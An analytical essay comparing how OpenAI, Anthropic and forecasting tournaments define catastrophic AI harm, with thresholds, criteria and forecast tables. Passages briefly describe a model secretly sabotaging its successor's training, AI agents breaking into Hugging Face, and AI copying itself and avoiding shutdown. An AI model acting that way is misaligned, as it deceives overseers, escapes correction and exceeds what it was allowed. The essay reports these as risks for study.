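In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework. But its November safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), still covers the three kinds of capability that version 2 tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

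### What OpenAI's number counts

OpenAI says it set a high bar for "severe harm" so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with smaller harms. That is a good reason to set a high bar, but it doesn't explain why the bar should be thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands, and OpenAI gives no further reason.

The financial threshold refers to "economic damage", which is broader than the property damage in California's law and harder to add up. Suppose a new model puts translators and accountants out of work and costs them $300 billion in wages, while their customers save $400 billion. Someone who adds up gains and losses across society will find no damage. Someone who thinks cheaper translations can't make up for a translator's lost job will count $300 billion, which meets the threshold. Even if they agree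 on every figure, they can reach different conclusions about whether the harm was severe, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it means gross or net losses.

The 2023 version also stated that catastrophic risk included existential risk. Version 2 leaves this out, but it still covers violent extinction, which would kill far more than thousands of people. It does not cover outcomes B and D, in which AI systems or a dictator take all power but nobody has to die or become poorer. The 2023 wording could cover both, because many writers count a permanent loss of control or freedom as an existential catastrophe.

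### Five criteria before any number applies

OpenAI "tracks" some capabilities, meaning that it tests major new models for them and prepares safeguards in advance. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. Four of the criteria closely resemble those in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of early 2025, which OpenAI acknowledges as an influence. OpenAI added the fifth, measurability.

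1. *Plausible.* Someone must be able to identify a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm. This removes dangers that nobody can yet trace, including those that nobody has thought of.
2. *Measurable.* Tests of a model's capabilities must closely track the danger. This removes harms that depend mainly on how people and institutions respond to AI. No laboratory test of one model would reveal the handover of power in outcome B, for example.
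3. *Severe.* The harm must reach the thresholds for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
4. *Net new.* The outcome must be impossible with the tools of about 2021, at least on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. This removes harm that AI merely repeats.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. This removes slow damage that somebody could still repair, even if nobody does.

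Outcome E, in which faulty medical advice kills 100,000 people, far exceeds the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's definition. The definition also lacks the single-incident rule that excludes E in California. But E would probably fail two of OpenAI's other criteria, because doctors made fatal mistakes long before 2021 and a health service can withdraw a faulty tool once it notices the pattern. None of OpenAI's three tracked categories covers medical error.

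Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude severe ones, such as nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 but moved them in 2025 to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting the same thresholds. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material. A nuclear explosion in a city would still easily kill thousands, however hard the risk is to test. The criterion is defensible as a rule about where effort does the most good, since a company can't set a test threshold for something it can't test. But the resulting list contains severe harms that suit this method of prevention, which aren't necessarily the worst things AI could do.

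### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in the 2023 version, and OpenAI graded it on the same scale as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model would be a "medium" risk if its writing was as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. It would be "high" if it matched someone able to change opinion across a country, and "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described that last ability as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Under the 2023 rules, the company could not deploy a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards.

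In 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It pointed out that it already prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation, and argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It concluded that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which ones.

Plausibility is an unlikely candidate, because OpenAI had described the causal path itself two years earlier. So is measurability, since researchers can count how many people change their minds after a conversation with a model. Novelty is also unlikely, because OpenAI's test takes cost into account, and although propaganda is ancient, a skilled persuader for every voter at almost no cost is new. The remaining candidates are severity and speed. A manipulated election need not kill anyone, and there is no accepted method for estimating its damage in money. The losing side can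 also win the next election, if one is held.

OpenAI seems to have dropped persuasion largely because what voters lose when someone manipulates them can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Anyone who thinks subverting a national election is among the worst uses of AI can accept all of OpenAI's facts and still reject its list. OpenAI could reply that it handles the problem by banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. That reply has some force, but those measures don't include the 2023 rule against deploying a model that is too persuasive. The change also removed the category closest to outcome D, the permanent dictatorship.

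Google DeepMind and Meta do not define the harm by a general number of victims. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm". In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, the company added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it covers. Meta's 2025 framework focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and describes a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity.

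### What Anthropic's plain meaning covers

The plain meaning of "catastrophic" is of limited help here. A single death can be catastrophic in the ordinary sense, as Senator Wiener said of the chatbot suicides, but Anthropic clearly has something larger in mind. It refers to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", and which harms count as the most severe depends on what else could happen. The 30 million deaths in outcome A are plainly among them when compared with the worst industrial accidents, but might not be when compared with human extinction.

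Anthropic's two examples, existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, therefore have to supply much of the meaning. "Destabilization" is a thick term here because it suggests that the system deserved to be stable. The abolition of slavery destabilized a transatlantic economy, but hardly anyone now regards abolition as a catastrophe.

The examples can cover outcomes B and D, but less easily than it may seem. The dictator in D might cause great instability while seizing power, but the result is permanent order. In B, nothing need ever become unstable. Both outcomes count most clearly if an "existential threat" includes the permanent loss of freedom or control. If it means only a threat of extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues would prefer, neither counts. Anthropic has left itself free to choose the broader reading, but someone at the company has to make that moral judgement.

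Anthropic's policy is more specific about *novel* chemical and biological weapons, for which it sets the benchmark at events "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than 7,000 times the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold. A new pathogen that could kill 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but fall far below Anthropic's benchmark. For known weapons, Anthropic refers only to "catastrophic damages".

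Unlike thresholds joined by "or", a comparison with a familiar event lets people consider the deaths, the lost income and the closed schools together, so a disaster slightly less deadly than COVID-19 but much more destructive in other ways can still count. The drawback is that people have to decide how to weigh those losses. If a pathogen killed three million children, it would cause a fifth as many deaths as the pandemic but roughly as many lost years of life, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people. Whether the two disasters are "comparable" depends on which measure is right.

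Anthropic uses another kind of definition for AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It describes the danger as sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would usually go unnoticed. For example, a model might hide a flaw in its successor's training and so raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 5%. This would meet Anthropic's definition immediately, even if no one had been hurt.

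Expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by probability, gives one reason to treat the added risk as a grave harm. If the later catastrophe would kill 800 million people, an extra 4% chance of it amounts to 32 million deaths on average, about the toll of outcome A. But some philosophers deny that a risk harms anyone if the feared event never happens. They can still call the sabotage reckless, but they would not count it as a loss comparable to even a few dozen deaths. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether the risk itself is a harm, but it treats preventing the rise in risk as deserving the same kind of effort as preventing a weapon of mass destruction.

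The policy also deals with power more directly than OpenAI's number does. Anthropic worries that AI systems able to automate research could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It recommends that developers of such systems prevent even their own chief executives from bypassing the rules on using those systems. That would help against outcome D if the would-be dictator worked at an AI company. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

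### One company, two definitions

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI says the older framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", and its announcement describes the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious dangers. Both frameworks use the phrase "severe harm", but in the governance framework it includes harm above California's thresholds. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a severe harm under the governance framework but not under the older one.

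This is untidy but consistent, because a company can report an event to a state agency and still hold that its most expensive safeguards should go to larger dangers. OpenAI's summary of the California law mentions only deaths, but the law also counts serious injuries. The error probably has no practical effect, because OpenAI introduces the number with "including" and says elsewhere that it means catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

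In the governance framework, OpenAI also brings back persuasion, under the European name "harmful manipulation". European law could make OpenAI list this danger, but the company has not yet said how much manipulation would be too much. It describes three levels of increasing risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

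### Can outsiders check the definition?

A number's main advantage is that outsiders can apply it. If criminals killed 3,000 people with a model's help, any newspaper could establish that the event met OpenAI's definition, but nobody could prove that it met Anthropic's. A number also makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide, just before a profitable release, that the harm it fears isn't so bad.

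But safety policies are supposed to prevent these events, so a company has to act before anyone dies. OpenAI's policy triggers action based on a model's capabilities. For example, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff use the number of deaths earlier, when they decide which capabilities could lead to severe harm, and outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

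Events in 2026 showed that OpenAI may act long before harm reaches its number. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but nobody died. In August, OpenAI found evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Acting on a warning so far below the threshold for severe harm was sensible, but an outsider who knew only the number could not have predicted what the company would do.

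A company that admits a model is dangerous must still judge whether its precautions are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, calls the standard for models at the "high" level "super vague". A precise definition of harm helps outsiders little if the company can decide for itself what protection is sufficient.

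There is also a reasonable case for open wording. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared precise rules, such as a speed limit, with open standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Writing a precise rule takes work in advance, which is worthwhile if the same situation recurs often. For rare and varied situations, it often takes less effort to write a standard and let a judge settle the details when a case arises. AI catastrophes are rare and varied, which favours an open phrase.

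Kaplow's comparison, however, assumes a judge other than the driver. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic plans to have outside experts publish comments on its risk assessments. At present it requires such a review only when a report covers its most capable models and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for one. The reviewers can say they disagree but can't overrule the company. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and says third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate.

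A company can rewrite its definition at any time, with or without a number in it. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. OpenAI can change its number by publishing a new document, while changing the number in California's law takes a vote of the legislature. Outsiders will at least notice if "thousands" becomes "tens of thousands", but they may not notice if a company gradually comes to read "catastrophic" more narrowly, because the text stays the same. A number is therefore better for holding a company to a promise, though an open phrase is better for describing what people fear. A policy could use both by counting any outcome with at least a stated number of deaths as catastrophic and leaving room for other harms of similar gravity.

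### Weighing risks against benefits

Defining a catastrophe doesn't settle how large a risk of one is acceptable. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Suppose a new model will save 10,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of outcome A this year, or 3,000 deaths on average. Someone who decides by expected value would release it.

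Many people would refuse. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants wasn't meant for accidents this large, but if extended to one with 30 million deaths, it would tolerate such an accident about once in 900 quadrillion years. Others would object that most of the people at risk never agreed to it, and that the patients who benefit may not be the people who would die. John Rawls similarly objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism adds up everyone's gains and losses as if separate people were one person, who can reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. These critics may accept Anthropic's definition of catastrophe and every probability in its report, but still disagree with how the company uses the definition to make a decision.

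The comparison is harder still for outcomes B and D. Deaths from a pathogen and lives saved by new drugs can both be counted in lives, but to weigh a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship against a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a company would have to decide how much freedom a gain in health is worth. A definition broad enough to include B and D therefore requires more moral judgement both to interpret and to apply.

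Another problem is that both companies' policies depend partly on what competitors do. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may argue that its own models add relatively little, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change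 and stay more protective than the competitor.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian would tell him to take it. Williams thought this was far from obvious, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves that we don't have for what others do when we refuse. An AI company that accepts Williams's view could not justify a dangerous release merely by showing that a rival's would be worse. It could still point out that George has no influence over the other chemist, whereas a leading company may be able to change what its rivals do by staying in the race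 or leaving it.

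## Forecasts of events that kill a tenth of humanity

Forecasters have to define "catastrophic" in advance because they want to find out afterwards who was right, whereas an AI company can decide what the word covers when a case comes up. Many people in the AI industry sum up their fears as "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events, and no later event could show which of them had the better judgement.

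Forecasting tournaments avoid this with resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer to a question is yes or no, which organisers apply strictly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

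Deaths are a good basis for settling forecasts because most governments register them, and people of every moral outlook will arrive at roughly the same total. Nobody keeps a comparable register of lost freedom or lost potential. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: some questions are easy to settle but may not matter much, while others plainly matter but are hard to settle. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a forum comment that the institute later struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia".

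### Why a tenth?

The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, goes back at least to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, covers events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". According to HuffPost, the 1918 flu killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. These figures don't single out a tenth as the threshold, since an eighth would also fall between them. In 1999 the writer Austen Atkinson had set the threshold at a quarter.

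Forecasters kept the threshold of a tenth of humanity but dropped "comparable impact", which, like "comparable severity" in California's vetoed bill, requires a judgement about how bad a harm is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) requires only a fall of that size within a five-year period. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), a study of 272 experts, does require such a judgement, however, because it counts "intangible impacts" alongside a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

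### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both numbers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Another of the institute's summaries gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

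The organisers defined two outcomes. In a catastrophe, more than 10% of humans die within five years. In an extinction, humanity dies out or fewer than 5,000 people remain. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI would cause each of them:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
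| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions. Their figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's results for all causes combined, which Rodriguez and Harris (2024) also report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts of all kinds gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

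The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they come. This method doesn't need a verifiable event, and Karger and colleagues proposed using it even for questions that can never be settled, such as which explanation is the most convincing. The organisers could have scored forecasts of a permanent dystopia in the same way, but the forecasters would still have needed a shared idea of what a dystopia is, because the median of answers to different questions means very little.

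These medians are weak evidence about the real risk. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, and that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. The format of a question can also change the answer. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, their median was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, which had different example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages.

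### From 62% to 1%

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included two very different thresholds for AI disasters.

The lower one was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. California's definition, which sets nearly the same death threshold, probably excludes simple errors.

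The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. The figures for 2100 are 2% and 10%. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The 62% isn't strictly comparable with the 1% and 5%, because only the latter two are conditional on the pace of progress. But an expert who gives 1% for slow progress, 5% for rapid progress and something in between for a middling pace must give between 1% and 5% overall. Raising the threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity therefore lowers such an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 62% to between 1% and 5%, even though the expert is no more optimistic about AI. Depending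 on the threshold, a newspaper could truthfully report that experts think an AI catastrophe is likely or that they think it very unlikely.

Other figures from this wave are also conditional. Assuming the smaller kind of event happens at all, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Deciding whether AI caused a nuclear war that began with a misread radar signal would require a causal judgement, but not a moral one.

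### People who would have died anyway

About 64 million people die in an ordinary year, so a question about deaths needs a baseline. The institute describes LEAP's 10% threshold in two ways. In one, a catastrophe is an event "leading to the deaths of" more than 10% of the world's population. In the other, forecasters take everyone living when a five-year window opens and judge whether more than a tenth of them will be dead when it closes. Read literally, the second description includes deaths from old age, cancer and traffic accidents.

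The difference is large. INED's *All countries*, a French demographic institute's table of the UN's current figures, gives a world population of 8.30 billion and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Over five years that comes to

5 × 7.7 = 38.5 deaths per 1,000 people, or about 3.9%,

which is 320 million people. (Leaving out babies born during the five years would lower the figure slightly.) If all these deaths count, a catastrophe has to supply only the rest. Suppose it strikes on the first day and kills a share *k* of humanity at random, and the survivors then die at the ordinary rate. The total reaches 10% when

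k + (1 − k) × 0.0385 = 0.10,

which gives *k* = 6.4%. If it strikes on the last day, it needs to kill about 6.2%.

Metaculus uses a third baseline. Its question is about a fall in population, so births count as well as deaths. At today's rates the world's population grows by about 4% in five years, and an event would have to offset this growth before it could reduce the population by 10%.

| What has to reach 10% | Share the event must kill | People |
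|---|---|---|
| Deaths that the event causes | 10% | 830 million |
| All deaths among people alive at the start | About 6% | 510 to 530 million |
| The net fall in population | About 14% | 1.1 to 1.2 billion |

Karger and colleagues open their paper with one of the gloomiest scenarios for this century, a biological and nuclear war that kills at least 600 million people, ten times as many as the Second World War. Six hundred million is 7.2% of humanity, so the war would be a catastrophe under the 10% rule only if deaths from other causes also counted.

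Most LEAP forecasters probably had deaths from the event in mind, since the question was about an AI-related catastrophe, and few people could say how much their 1% forecast should change if the threshold were 6%. The ambiguity would matter far more to whoever had to settle the question, but it does confuse forecasters too. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one forecaster recalls nearly rating it extremely likely that some unlisted cause would kill over a million people in a year, before noticing that the ten leading causes of death, all diseases, already do so.

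The literal wording would also become easier to satisfy as the world's population ages. These figures use the crude death rate, which is higher in an older population even if people are equally healthy at each age (Our World in Data, *Death rate*, 2024). If that rate reached 12 deaths per 1,000 people a year, ordinary mortality would account for 6% in five years, and an event that killed little more than 4% would be enough.

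### Moral choices in the 10% rule

Once the baseline is clear, anyone can apply the 10% rule without making a moral judgement, although choosing this rule over others involves several.

One moral choice is to count a share of humanity instead of a number of people. If the 1918 flu killed one person in twenty, about 90 million people died. The Black Death, at one in six of a much smaller population, killed perhaps 75 million. On these figures, the Black Death was a global catastrophe by the 10% rule but the flu was not, even though it killed more people. Anyone who thinks a death matters equally however many other people are alive will reject that ranking. A defender can reply that losing a tenth of all farmers, doctors and engineers endangers civilisation. That is a good reason to watch the share, but it concerns what happens after the deaths, which a forecaster could ask about directly.

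The five-year window leaves out slow harm. Suppose AI-driven pollution killed 125 million people a year for 40 years. It would kill 5 billion people in all, but no more than about 7.5% of today's population in any five years. Sudden losses are harder to adapt to, which is a reason to treat them as a separate problem, but not a reason to think 5 billion slow deaths are less bad than 830 million fast ones.

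Asking whether an event will kill a tenth of humanity gives no weight to people not yet born. The answer is "yes" both for a disaster that kills 11% of humanity, after which society recovers, and for one that kills everyone. The tournament's extinction question distinguishes the two but doesn't indicate how much worse extinction would be, which philosophers dispute. Even that question can miss the loss of future generations. If an engineered virus made everyone infertile in 2030 without killing anybody, the answer in 2100 would still be "no", because far more than 5,000 people born before 2030 would be alive.

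A painless death also counts the same as slow starvation, and the survivors' suffering doesn't count. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than prolonging life could think a disaster that kills 5% of people and leaves the rest in misery is worse than one that kills 11% in their sleep.

Forecasters have a good defence, because people who disagree about why death is bad can still settle such a question by reading the same mortality statistics. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez that disagreements about policy are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. He compared the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that central banks follow. The comparison is a good one because inflation figures also depend on a contestable choice. Most consumer price indices give more weight to households that spend more, so they reflect the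 purchases of the rich more than those of the poor. Economists who object to this weighting still use the indices because they know what the indices measure.

This defence applies to the forecast but not to every use of it. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction by then (0.38% against 0.074%). A foundation that wants to fund work on the greater danger will choose nuclear weapons if it defines catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, and AI if it defines it as extinction. More forecasting can't settle which definition to use, because that depends on how much worse extinction is than the loss of a tenth of humanity. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups of participants would give AI the largest share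 of extra money and researchers for these risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

### The five test outcomes as forecasting questions

| Outcome | 50 deaths or $100 billion | More than 10% die in five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-designed pathogen kills 30 million | Yes | No | No |
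| B: AI systems make every major decision, irreversibly, and people live well | No | No | No |
| C: voluntary extinction with happy AI successors | No | No | No |
| D: permanent dictatorship with rising living standards | No | No | No |
| E: 100,000 deaths from bad medical advice, 20 at a time | Unclear | No | No |

None of the five outcomes meets the 10% threshold. The most serious case it misses is Outcome A, in which the pathogen would have to kill 28 times as many people to qualify. The lower threshold easily covers A. It covers E only if 5,000 separate errors by the same kind of software count as one event. California's single-incident rule raises the same difficulty.

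Outcome C takes two centuries, so it can't be complete by 2100. With a later deadline, whether it counted as a catastrophe would depend on whether AI caused people to have so few children, and the conscious successors would not count as survivors however well they lived. As births fall in C, the population ages until more than 10% of people die of natural causes within five years. Read literally, the definition would include this peaceful decline if it didn't require AI to cause the catastrophe.

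No death threshold, however low, can cover B or D. LEAP comes closer to D with a separate question about how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, will classify as authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will be four or more by 2040. "Authoritarian" is a thick term, but the company makes the moral judgement, and forecasters can predict its classifications without agreeing on what the term means.

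## Turning existential catastrophe into a question forecasters can settle

A forecasting question that covers outcomes such as B and D has to count more than deaths. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to define a wider class of AI disasters while keeping strict resolution criteria. AI experts and superforecasters had ended its 2022 tournament far apart on the danger of AI, so the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The two sides first had to define the disaster they were arguing about.

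*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a March 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate among 22 people. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The two groups debated in an online forum and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

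The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average.

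### A million-year test

The organisers had wanted a definition close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. Criteria for lost potential proved even harder to write than criteria for a permanent dystopia, so they settled on something more concrete. An existential catastrophe happens if, by 2100, any of these comes about:

- humanity goes extinct;
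- world output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years;
- the human population falls below 1 million and stays there for at least a million years.

Applying these words requires no moral judgement, but anyone who wanted to confirm a collapse would have to wait more than three times the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. A definition can be purely descriptive even if nobody will ever be able to check it. In practice, whoever settled the question in 2100 would have to predict whether a ruined civilisation could recover, which would be very hard but wouldn't depend on moral premises.

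The economic threshold is about $1 trillion a year, or 1% of world output in 2022. One sceptic calculated that a fall to that level would mean at least 85% of the population had died, and did not object to calling it existential. The estimate is about right, since $1 trillion a year would support roughly 1.3 billion people, about 16% of the population, at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of the time, $2.15 a day.

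The population threshold is easier to dispute. Suppose 900,000 people survive, and the population stays at that size for a million years, living in peace and comfort. If each person lives for 80 years, about 11 billion people will have good lives, more than are alive today. The definition still counts this as an existential catastrophe. Someone who measures the loss by the trillions of good lives a larger population could have had would agree, but someone who cares about how well people live, rather than how many there are, could call the same future a great success.

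The resolution criteria also contain a moral judgement. They don't count it as a catastrophe if all humans choose to become digital entities, even though no biological humans would remain. This exemption assumes that digital people would carry on whatever makes humanity worth preserving. Anyone who values the biological species for its own sake will disagree, and so will anyone who doubts that a digital copy would be conscious, because if it weren't, everyone would have unintentionally killed themselves. The exemption doesn't extend to outcome C, in which people have few children and leave AI successors behind. Without the 2100 deadline, the criteria would count C as an extinction, provided AI caused it.

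The organisers left unclear cases to a panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Half would come from its work on global health and half from its work on long-run risks. This is a sensible way to balance two moral outlooks, but it settles the dispute between them through the choice of panel members.

### How the definition changes the disagreement

The institute also asked both groups about less extreme outcomes. These are the medians, with the ratio between them:

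| What counts as the disaster | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, loss of over half the population, or very low well-being, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Replacing permanent collapse with the death of 60% of humanity made the sceptics' median eight times as high. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places. But the gap between the two groups grew from 20 to 31 percentage points, so the new definition brought them closer only if one compares ratios. Someone who decides by expected value should compare differences, because an extra 31 percentage points of probability means far more expected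 deaths than an extra 1 point, whatever the ratio.

The last two rows come from a survey of long-term outcomes that a participant suggested. People who had argued for two months without agreeing turned out to hold similar views about the next thousand years. Their disagreement was partly about timing, since the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

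The two groups also feared different things. Before 2100, the concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction (by human design, by an AI system's design, or by accident) add up to 15.5%, and those for very low well-being add up to 3%. The sceptics' figures are 0.06% for extinction and 6.5% for very low well-being, about twice the concerned group's figure. These totals are rough because medians can't strictly be added.

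A broad definition can thus lead people who expect very different futures to give similar probabilities. Whether the sceptics were more optimistic depends on how bad a miserable world is compared with an empty one. A philosopher who gives priority to preventing suffering might find the sceptics' forecast for this century more alarming than the concerned group's. The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best case, giving a median probability of 38% to a future with very high well-being, against 13.5% for the sceptics.

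### Letting people judge their own lives

The institute based its well-being forecasts on a measure from the *World Happiness Report*. Pollsters ask people to imagine a ladder with ten steps, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say where they stand. The institute took each country's average and used the median country's score, which for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia's 5.68 out of 10. It defined very low well-being as a score below 4 and very high well-being as a score above 8. The concerned group thought it quite likely that the median country would score above 8, higher than Finland, then the happiest country, at 7.8.

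The measure is a clever way to define a dystopia. Forecasters don't have to agree on what makes a life good, because the people living in that future judge it themselves. Their answers to a poll are facts, and are far easier to check than whether poverty lasts a million years.

The threshold of 4 still needs a defence. India scored 4.04 in the same report, so a world in which the median country was slightly less satisfied than India would count as one of the bad outcomes, though few people would describe life in India that way. Using the median country also gives Iceland as much weight as India. China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, but their populations could become miserable while the median country's score barely moved.

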